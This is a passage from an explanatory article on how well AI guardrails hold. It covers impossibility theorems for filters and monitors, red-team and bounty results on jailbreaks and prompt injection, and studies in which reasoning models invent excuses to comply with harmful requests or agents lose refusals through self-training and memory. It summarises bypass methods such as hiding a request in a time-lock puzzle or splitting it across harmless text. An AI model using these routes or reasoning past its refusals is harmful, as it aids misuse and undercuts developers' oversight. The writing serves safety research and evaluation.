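The proof draws the prompt from *P*₋, which nobody can extract from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, to behave badly, then fed the text it produced to the ordinary chat version. A few sentences were enough to turn the chat version's behaviour score negative. This is evidence that the mechanism can operate in a real model, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the test is weak evidence about models in use now.

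Finally, the theorem scores one sentence at a time. Wolf and colleagues say it could cover longer outputs by scoring paragraphs instead, with different values of *α* and *β*. They did not extend the theorem to an agent whose input changes as its tools return results.

### Filters on prompts and outputs

The theorem covers a model on its own, but developers usually add filters. One kind of filter rewrites dangerous prompts before the model reads them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such filter can at once be continuous (giving similar prompts similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every output safe.

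To see why, we can place prompts on a line from 0 to 1 by how dangerous the model's response would be, and call everything below 0.5 safe. The filter leaves prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because the filter is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, which isn't safe but is only borderline. To prove that clearly unsafe prompts get through too, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises steeply enough near the border.

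The whole theory has been checked with the proof assistant Lean, so the mathematics is sound, but it applies to few of the filters that companies use. The theorem requires a continuous filter, and a classifier that blocks some prompts outright isn't continuous because it jumps from allowed to blocked. The theorem also doesn't cover output filters, safety training or human review.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that do reject prompts. They assume the filter runs much faster than the model, since a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a form of encryption that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open. An attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The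 model has enough time to open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't and so can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe. It also depends on a model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They have therefore proved that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but not that any particular chatbot has undetectable harmful prompts. They point out that contrived weaknesses sometimes matter in practice. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case.

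Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, even those with more computing time than the model. The result matters only where harm is hard to recognise, because they say an output filter is otherwise trivial to build. A shop can easily check whether a refund is above $50, for instance. Their example of a hard case is a long business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients.

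Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) similarly suggests that stronger external filters may not be enough, and that developers may have to change what the model can represent or how it reasons. This may well be right for harms that are hard to judge, but Ball and colleagues' theorems don't support it for a limit on refunds.

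For some rules, no filter can be perfect, even with unlimited computing time. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, assume that a model could produce any finite text. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the rule is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given text breaks it. This is because a perfect filter is itself such an algorithm, and any such algorithm can serve as the filter.

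An algorithm can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can always tell whether a program would delete the customer database. A program could run a long calculation and delete the database only when the calculation finishes. To judge that program, a filter has to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, which no algorithm can do in every case. Any filter enforcing a ban on such programs gets infinitely many texts wrong, and one that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless texts.

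A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum error rate, and that a perfect filter exists in principle once outputs have a maximum length, although no general method can build it. But a low error rate in ordinary use doesn't protect against people who look for the errors. If one request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster who beats the filter half the time and takes $400 with each success, the shop loses at least 20 cents per request on average, however well the filter handles honest customers.

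The shop can protect the database more simply by running the program and stopping it when it tries to delete the database, rather than reading the program and predicting what it will do. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions if it sees every action and can stop each one.

### What a monitor can enforce

The general theory of such monitors comes from the computer scientist Fred Schneider. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers mechanisms that monitor a system's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls, reference monitors and most operating-system protections work this way.

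A monitor of this kind observes only one run of the system, up to the present, so it can't compare that run with others. It must block a forbidden step even if a later step could correct it, because the system might stop before then. Every violation must also show up after a finite number of steps, because otherwise the monitor could never detect it. Rules that fit these restrictions are called safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind cannot enforce any other rule.

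One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the system has read a file. It allows messages until the first read, then halts the system at any attempt to send one.

By contrast, the monitor can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. Suppose a seller must eventually deliver every paid order. However late an order is, the seller could still deliver it tomorrow, so the monitor never detects a violation. It can block the seller from doing anything else until the order is delivered, but it can't make the seller deliver it.

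A deadline turns this into a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it by halting the system, because the deadline will still pass. If the deadline instead counts the system's own steps, the monitor can satisfy the rule by halting the system before it takes one too many, although the customer still won't have the order.

A mechanism that can delay actions can enforce more rules than one that must decide on each action immediately. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to agents that use tools and considers a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A gate that must allow or block each payment immediately can't enforce this rule without also blocking payments that would have been confirmed. A mechanism that holds each payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce it.

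Some rules can be checked only by comparing several possible runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but may not let the reasons for busy slots affect what it offers. Suppose the user is busy on Monday and free on Tuesday and Wednesday. The assistant offers Tuesday if the Monday appointment is a confidential interview, and Wednesday if it is an ordinary meeting. Either offer looks acceptable on its own, but the choice of day leaks information about the appointment.

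Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch none of these leaks. The rule is about differences between runs, so any single run complies with it, and any alarm about a single run is false. They also had nine language models screen an example. The models approved the individual actions almost every time, but flagged the problem when given both runs side by side. None of the six agent guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. Even a guardrail that did could gather only statistical evidence, because an agent that acts partly at random might offer different days by chance.

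### Three rules for the shop's agent

Suppose the shop tells its refund agent never to send out the customer list. If the rule only bans attaching that file to an email, it names a specific action and a monitor can enforce it. But the agent could also paste the names into a message or upload them to a website. Schneider warned that a rule about sending covers only the ways of sending that its author has identified, and that some ways may be hidden deep in the system.

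If the rule means that outsiders must learn nothing from the list, it becomes a rule about differences between runs, like the one for the calendar. The agent breaks it if its messages would have been different with a different list. The shop could instead adopt a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, such as no messages after the agent opens the list. This would prevent leaks by message, but the agent could no longer tell a customer that a refund had gone through.

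A rule never to mislead the user is much harder to enforce. The agent uses the same action to send a misleading reply as an honest one, so the monitor has to judge the text before delivery, as a filter does. Amer and colleagues prove that no perfect filter exists even for false statements of arithmetic, if the model can produce all of them. They also caution that nothing can be proved from the word "deception" alone, until someone defines exactly which property of which outputs the rule forbids. The shop can enforce part of the rule, for example by blocking any reply that quotes a price different from the one in its database, but the agent could still mislead customers about everything else.

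Many practical rules are partly checkable. In Ray's example of an assistant that handles email and payments, code can check a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved people also requires deciding whether a message contains personal information, usually with a fallible classifier. Ray's guarantee for a gate that relies on this classifier holds only if the classifier's answers are right. An error rate measured in advance may not hold in use, because an agent may try something different after a block.

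The third rule is that the agent must never change its own limits. One of Schneider's examples is an access-rights monitor that treats granting or removing a right like any other step it can allow or refuse. A ban on the agent changing its own permissions is therefore a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it if it observes every route by which those permissions can change.

### What a guarantee covers

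A monitor guarantees only the rule as written, and only if the monitor works correctly and the agent can't bypass it. Schneider's method assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step, can stop the system, and is isolated from it. These assumptions overlap with Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. If the agent can edit the monitor's records, the monitor is no longer isolated, so the theorem doesn't apply to the shop.

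Writing the rule correctly is difficult too. *Tether* describes a system that tries to produce a machine-checked proof that a policy never lets an agent reach a specified bad state. The policy in its experiments has 24 rules plus many exemptions and lists of permitted items, and the paper describes policies of this size as easy to get wrong. A proof can catch many of those mistakes, but only for bad states that someone has specified.

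The terms in a rule also have to mean what its author intended. Siu and colleagues point out that a command to delete a file can be routine cleanup or an attack, depending on who asked for it and why, and that there may be no perfect way to check either. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. The system might learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, and it would still stop every time because both require stopping. If engineers then reused it in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, it could drive on towards a pedestrian without breaking its formal rule.

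## How well learned guardrails withstand attack in tests

A theorem can show that some input defeats a learned guardrail, but not how much time or money an attacker would need to find it. Most attackers will give up if the search takes a team of specialists several months, but the guardrail will stop almost nobody if the input is already on a public forum. Testers estimate the effort required by attacking guardrails themselves, which is called red-teaming, a term borrowed from the military.

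### How testers measure robustness

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or forbidden goals for which a guardrail fails. The two shares can differ greatly. If a tester tries 100 prompts for each of ten forbidden goals, and one prompt per goal works, the attack success rate is 1% when counted by attempts and 100% when counted by goals.

The easiest test to run uses a fixed set of attacks, usually prompts that worked on earlier models. Anyone can repeat it, and every model faces the same prompts, so it is useful for comparing models. But developers can also see the prompts, patch the well-known ones and train new models to refuse them, so a low attack success rate may mean only that the prompts are out of date.

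An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defence. Typically a program writes candidate prompts, scores how close each one came to working, and writes new ones based on the best. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the result depends on the attacker's budget and skill, so a defence that withstands one adaptive attack might still fail against a better one.

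People can also carry out the attacks, and testers then report how many hours experts needed to find one that worked. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. This reaches more people than any company employs, but the size of the prize affects who takes part and how long they keep trying.

These methods can produce very different results for similar systems. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) collects published success rates for attacks on agents that operate a computer. One attack that learns by trial and error succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another study's attacks succeeded 13% of the time against GPT-5 and 43% against DeepSeek-R1. The paper's own tests used hand-written templates to recreate the published techniques against two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The attacks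 succeeded in none of the 140 valid multi-step tests.

Better models probably explain part of that drop, since the highest published rates tend to come from older models or from the weakest model in each study. But a template keeps only the idea of an attack and loses the tuning that made it effective, so weaker attacks may also have contributed to the zero success rate. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The sample is also small. If the true success rate were 2%, 140 independent tests would still produce no successes about 6% of the time.

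### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts, which a program can do in minutes, has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. To keep it below 5% over 100 attempts, a guardrail would have to fail less than about once in 2,000 attempts.

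Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose one model always answers one forbidden request in every 100 and never answers the other 99, while a second model fails at random on 1% of all attempts. Both have an average failure rate of 1%. Repeating a request that the first model refuses will never work, but almost any request will eventually get through to the second if it is repeated enough. An attacker or developer can't tell from the average alone which kind of model they are dealing with.

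*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran an automated test of three Anthropic models, using another language model to rewrite prompts after each refusal. The attacks that worked usually did so within the first one or two rewrites. Further rewriting added little, and the models mostly kept refusing the remaining requests, at least against that attacker.

Attackers also succeed more often as they learn, and they differ greatly in skill. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes totals from its red-teaming contests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one set, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% broke a model. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a participant would have roughly even odds of at least one break after 25 attempts. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts, yet only 1,179 people, about a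 quarter, ever broke a model. Those who did averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others may have quit after a few tries, but a small group appears to have found methods that worked and reused them.

Reuse is most valuable when an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. Finding one may take thousands of failed attempts, but afterward nearly every attempt works, and the finder can share the method with unskilled people. The success rate may fall again if developers patch the flaw or ban the accounts that use it. The effort needed to find the first universal jailbreak is therefore often more informative than the average success rate.

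### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the team's adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

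The defences fall into four groups. The first adds wording to the prompt, such as marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request after any outside material. The second trains the model on known attacks. The third uses a separate detector to check the model's input or output. The fourth relies on a secret, such as a hidden test phrase that the model will fail to repeat if it is following injected instructions.

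| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added prompt wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% to 95% for MELON |

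The defences did far better against a benchmark's fixed attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of them, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2% on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues reached the higher rates using four existing approaches: calculating which changes to a prompt would help, training a model to write attacks, evolving prompts through repeated selection, and asking people to write attacks. For each defence, they chose the approach that seemed most likely to work.

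Attacks on MELON suggest that keeping a defence secret adds little protection. MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from injected text rather than the user. An automated attack designed without knowledge of this check still beat it 76% of the time. When the attacker knew how the defence worked, the success rate rose to 95%.

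Human attackers did better than the automated search. More than 500 people joined an online contest, and at least one of them succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. No one person necessarily succeeded in all the scenarios, but a real system also faces the combined efforts of everyone who attacks it.

The study's conditions favoured the attackers. They had large computing budgets, and the automated attack on the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which a company might hide. Most of the detectors were also small classifiers, far cheaper than those a leading developer can now use to protect its most capable model. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own evaluation method, so the rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences. Despite these limits, the original near-zero figures are still weak evidence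 of security. Such a figure from a fixed set of attacks shows that those attacks fail, but it is very little evidence that a new attack would fail too.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a much more heavily tested example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how the company redesigned it after attackers found gaps in the previous version, which used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's answer. Attackers got past both by spreading a harmful request across harmless-looking material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question.

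The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Used on its own, this cost 50% more computing than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages:

1. A linear probe watches every conversation. While a language model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. This costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute those numbers anyway.
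2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a small language model trained as a classifier examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. About 5.5% of traffic reached this second stage.

Combining the probe with the classifier helps partly because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

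To test the finished system, the company paid outsiders to look for a single method that would get answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as a universal jailbreak if it got answers to all eight. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak.

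That is a strong result compared with the twelve defences, but it is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. The previous version had 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The uncertainty is greater still because contestants build on their own earlier attempts.

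Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without enforcing its verdicts. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, whereas the first published version had refused 0.38%. The 0.05% includes any queries that it was right to flag, so the share of harmless queries refused would be lower. The final system also needs only 3.5% as much computing as the previous one. If that earlier system added about 23% to the cost of running the model, as its developers first reported, the new one would add roughly 1%, which is low enough for a company to leave it on.

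A footnote in the paper is more informative about security than the headline result. Before the final version, Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate one whose first stage was a small language model instead of a probe. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty then found some, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This supports Anderson's warning that failed break-ins do not show that a system is secure.

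### From minutes to hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute has red-teamed leading models since 2023, often before their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model with no safeguards.

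The effort required had risen, though. In tests concerning biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public flaw for one model. For another model, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to devise a new method. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

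The 40-fold figure shows an improvement, but it compares one attack on one system with one attack on another. The Institute also chose a field that developers defend unusually well, and progress elsewhere was slower. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the Institute's red team, said the team took about five hours to unlock biological requests and 10 minutes to unlock other harmful requests. A developer may train an extra classifier for one subject and rely on the model's ordinary refusals for the others.

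More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The Institute compared models' scores on a test of general ability with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model might recognise more tricks, but it can also understand codes and languages that a weaker classifier monitoring it can't. According to the Institute, the effort a company had put into its defences mattered most.

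Automation has since reduced the human effort needed to find jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Later results fit this pattern. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also says it took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, and describes the red team sending thousands of automated prompts to another system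 until it complied.

OpenAI rated all three versions of the next model, GPT-5.6, as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, so it had good reason to protect them well. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's safety documentation, the Institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and addressed them before release, but the Institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

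The six or seven hours of expert time needed to find an attack are a real obstacle for an impulsive amateur but a minor one for a criminal group or a government. Once somebody shares the method, other attackers can use it with almost no effort until the developer notices and patches it.

### The same attacks on four leading models

Hours are hard to compare across testers because one expert may be much faster than another. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried to give every model the same test and express the result in dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

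The test had 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical requests that would be harmful whatever the person's stated reason, and half were broader requests with obvious bad intent. Timm and colleagues assembled their attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

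Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the testing had three stages for each model and area. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of eight goals, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 goals for that area, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
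|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower bound on the cost, if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists. All the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

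Expertise made a large difference where the safeguards were weak. About one in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok 4.5, compared with three in four of those the expert chose. But the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently, since random attacks and the expert's attacks did best in the same areas. A developer could therefore find many of these weaknesses with a cheap automated search before releasing a model.

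The automatic grading probably undercounted successes. Timm and colleagues compared it with human judgements of 600 responses and found that it counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Even so, the difference between 385 and zero is far too large for grading errors to explain.

The two zeros are harder to interpret. A random sample of 1,000 combinations would very probably have included a universal jailbreak if more than about 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks. But the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist without the sample including one. The test also left out adaptive attacks because of their cost. FAR.AI rightly calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

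Other tests of the same two models confirm this. Before GPT-5.6 launched, the Institute used experts who could adjust their attacks, and it found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round. OpenAI had addressed those particular attacks by the time FAR.AI ran its fixed set of attacks. Similarly, the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its launch, because of a jailbreak for hacking. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

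In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the strongest automated attack broke Fable 5 on about 390 of 7,826 forbidden requests (5.0%). This is compatible with FAR.AI's zero because the study counts a request as broken if any prompt works on it, whereas FAR.AI requires one method to work on three-quarters of a subject. A model can pass FAR.AI's test and still leak answers one at a time. Having to get answers that way may seriously hinder somebody who needs help with every stage of building a weapon, but it may not hinder somebody who needs one particular answer.

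In the same study, Fable 5 failed on 2.7% of requests and the newer Fable 5.1 on 8.2%, counting only the two kinds of attack that both models faced. But the study used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so the increase may come from a better attacker.

Progress within one company can be just as uneven. Ten of the expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. This fits the Institute's finding that companies strengthen their safeguards subject by subject.

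An attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can also switch to Grok 4.5, or to a model with even weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro between 98% and 100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, so people can remove its refusals without a jailbreak. The risk to the public depends on how easily attackers can break the most vulnerable model capable enough to do harm, while a shop deciding whether to trust its own refund agent needs to know how easily they can break the model it uses.

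### Results for the newest models

FAR.AI's comparison dates from July 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. The most recent figures, for models that Gray Swan's tracker reported on in November, measure the chance that a single attempt will get forbidden help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
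| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which removes one weakness of fixed test sets. Even the lowest of these rates, 1.4%, would give an attacker a 76% chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts. That figure almost certainly misstates the real risk for any particular request, for the reasons given earlier, but it illustrates why a low rate per attempt doesn't show that a model is safe from a persistent attacker.

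In a Gray Swan contest in late November, people attacked 24 models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, failing in 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, failing in 11.4%. These per-attempt rates don't show whether anyone has a universal jailbreak for one of the models, or how many hours an expert would need to find one.

### What a successful attack is worth

Success rates don't measure how serious a breach is. A jailbreak that gets a model to swear counts the same as one that gives a novice working help with an explosive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Security teams already rate software flaws in a similar way so that they can fix the worst first.

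Jailbreaking a model may also make its answers worse, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by applying two disguise techniques to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% with one technique and 49% with the other. This effect is not a reliable defense, however. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the forbidden answers in their own test were accurate, but they cite more recent research in which the drop in quality disappeared as models became more capable. The Institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also appeared to leave its hacking ability intact.

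For agents, it also matters how long a breach lasts. FAR.AI's attacks consisted of chat messages, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and the test ended once the model had replied. In the Institute's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, the jailbreaks held while the models carried out long hacking tasks with tools, so a breach can last long enough for an agent to do substantial work.

In those tasks, though, the model was pursuing a goal the attacker had chosen. The published results show whether the model did the forbidden work, but not whether it encountered another guardrail along the way or tried to remove one without being told to.

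## Experiments in which a model's own reasoning, learning or rewriting weakens its guardrails

In those attack tests, people changed only a model's input. A guardrail can also weaken because the system itself changes, even with no attacker present. This can happen when a model gets more training, an agent saves notes on past jobs, or a program edits its own code.

A change that weakens a guardrail may be erosion, where the weakening is a side effect of something done for another purpose, or removal, where the weakening was the purpose. It is erosion if the change would still have happened had it left the guardrail intact, and removal if not. A company that trains its chatbot on algebra would have done so either way, so any lost refusals are erosion. Somebody who edits a downloaded model to stop it refusing would not have made the edit otherwise, so that is removal.

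Erosion only indirectly supports the argument that a breached system would remove its own limits. It shows how easily a learned limit can disappear, but not that a system would remove one itself.

### Reasoning past a refusal

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers often build one by taking a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and training it further on maths or programming problems. Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that the resulting models often write justifications for complying with requests that the original models refused, and then comply.

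In one example, a user asks for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The chain of thought first identifies this as a problem, then suggests that the user may be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the user never said so. The model goes on to help. In other cases the chain of thought treats the question as hypothetical or as material for a story. Attackers use the same excuses in ordinary jailbreaks, but here the model generates them itself.

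Yong and Bach tested open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, including small versions of DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and an Nvidia Nemotron model. Each received 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. The original chat models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. Self-jailbreaking explains only part of that increase, since 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed a chain of thought that contained an excuse for complying.

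The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked whether each request was safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. The models also did not copy their excuses from their reasoning training data. One of them, s1.1, was trained to reason on 1,000 science problems and puzzles, and a search of those examples for common excuses such as "maybe the user" found none.

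To see how an excuse, or self-jailbreaking sentence, affects a model, Yong and Bach looked for two patterns in the model's internal numbers. One tracks how inclined the model is to comply, and the other tracks how harmful it rates the request. In 102 hand-checked cases from the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. Yong and Bach then went back to the point just before the excuse and had the model rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. The rewritten sentences changed the compliance score by only −0.2 and the harmfulness score by only 0.1.

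The units are arbitrary, but the comparison is good evidence that the excuse itself makes the difference, because everything before it was identical. Pushing the internal numbers back towards "harmful" straight after an excuse also restored refusals, and a stronger push restored more.

To remedy this, Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 with only 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety mixed in with the 1,000 problems. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was as good at maths and science as before. However, about 37% of its safe responses still contained a self-jailbreaking excuse, which the model then didn't act on. An attacker might be able to exploit these remaining excuses.

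In *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) offers a broader explanation, blaming training on the average of humanity, "a pretty duplicitous species". That might explain where the excuses come from. But the original chat models learned from the same human writing and still refused nearly everything, so the extra training must also have played a part.

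This is erosion because the developers wanted better maths and would have run the same training even if it had not affected refusals. The results come from fairly small models with the chain of thought limited to 500 tokens (short pieces of text), so the rates are weak evidence about the leading commercial models of late 2026. The mechanism still matters for agents, because they reason before they act. A refund agent could reason that a manager has probably approved a $400 payment by phone, and if the only limit is a line in its prompt, that may be enough for it to issue the refund.

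### Learning from experience

An agent can go on changing after its developers release it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves through experience, and they use "misevolution" for cases where this leads to harm that nobody intended. In their description, four parts of an agent can change: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the sequence in which it calls models and combines their answers. After each task, an update rule *f* produces the next version of the agent:

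*θ*′ = *f*(*θ*, *τ*, *r*)

Here *θ* stands for the four parts together, *τ* is the record of what the agent did, and *r* is the feedback it received. Designers choose *f* to maximize total performance over many tasks. Unless the performance measure includes safety, a version that refuses less but completes as many tasks counts as equally good, and the update rule does nothing to preserve the refusals.

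For the first route, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on problems they generated themselves. Safety scores fell for every model. The decline was gradual in the two models the team tracked through 200 steps of self-training. Before a separate agent taught itself to operate a computer, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterward, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

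Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the model. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B did three rounds of ordinary software repairs and saved the lessons it drew from them. It refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests without those notes and 54.4% with them in its input. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) suggests why harmless notes might do this. It examined cases in which a retrieved memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and concluded that the memories were all about taking action. An agent that consults a long list of successful jobs sees many examples of doing what was asked and few of refusing.

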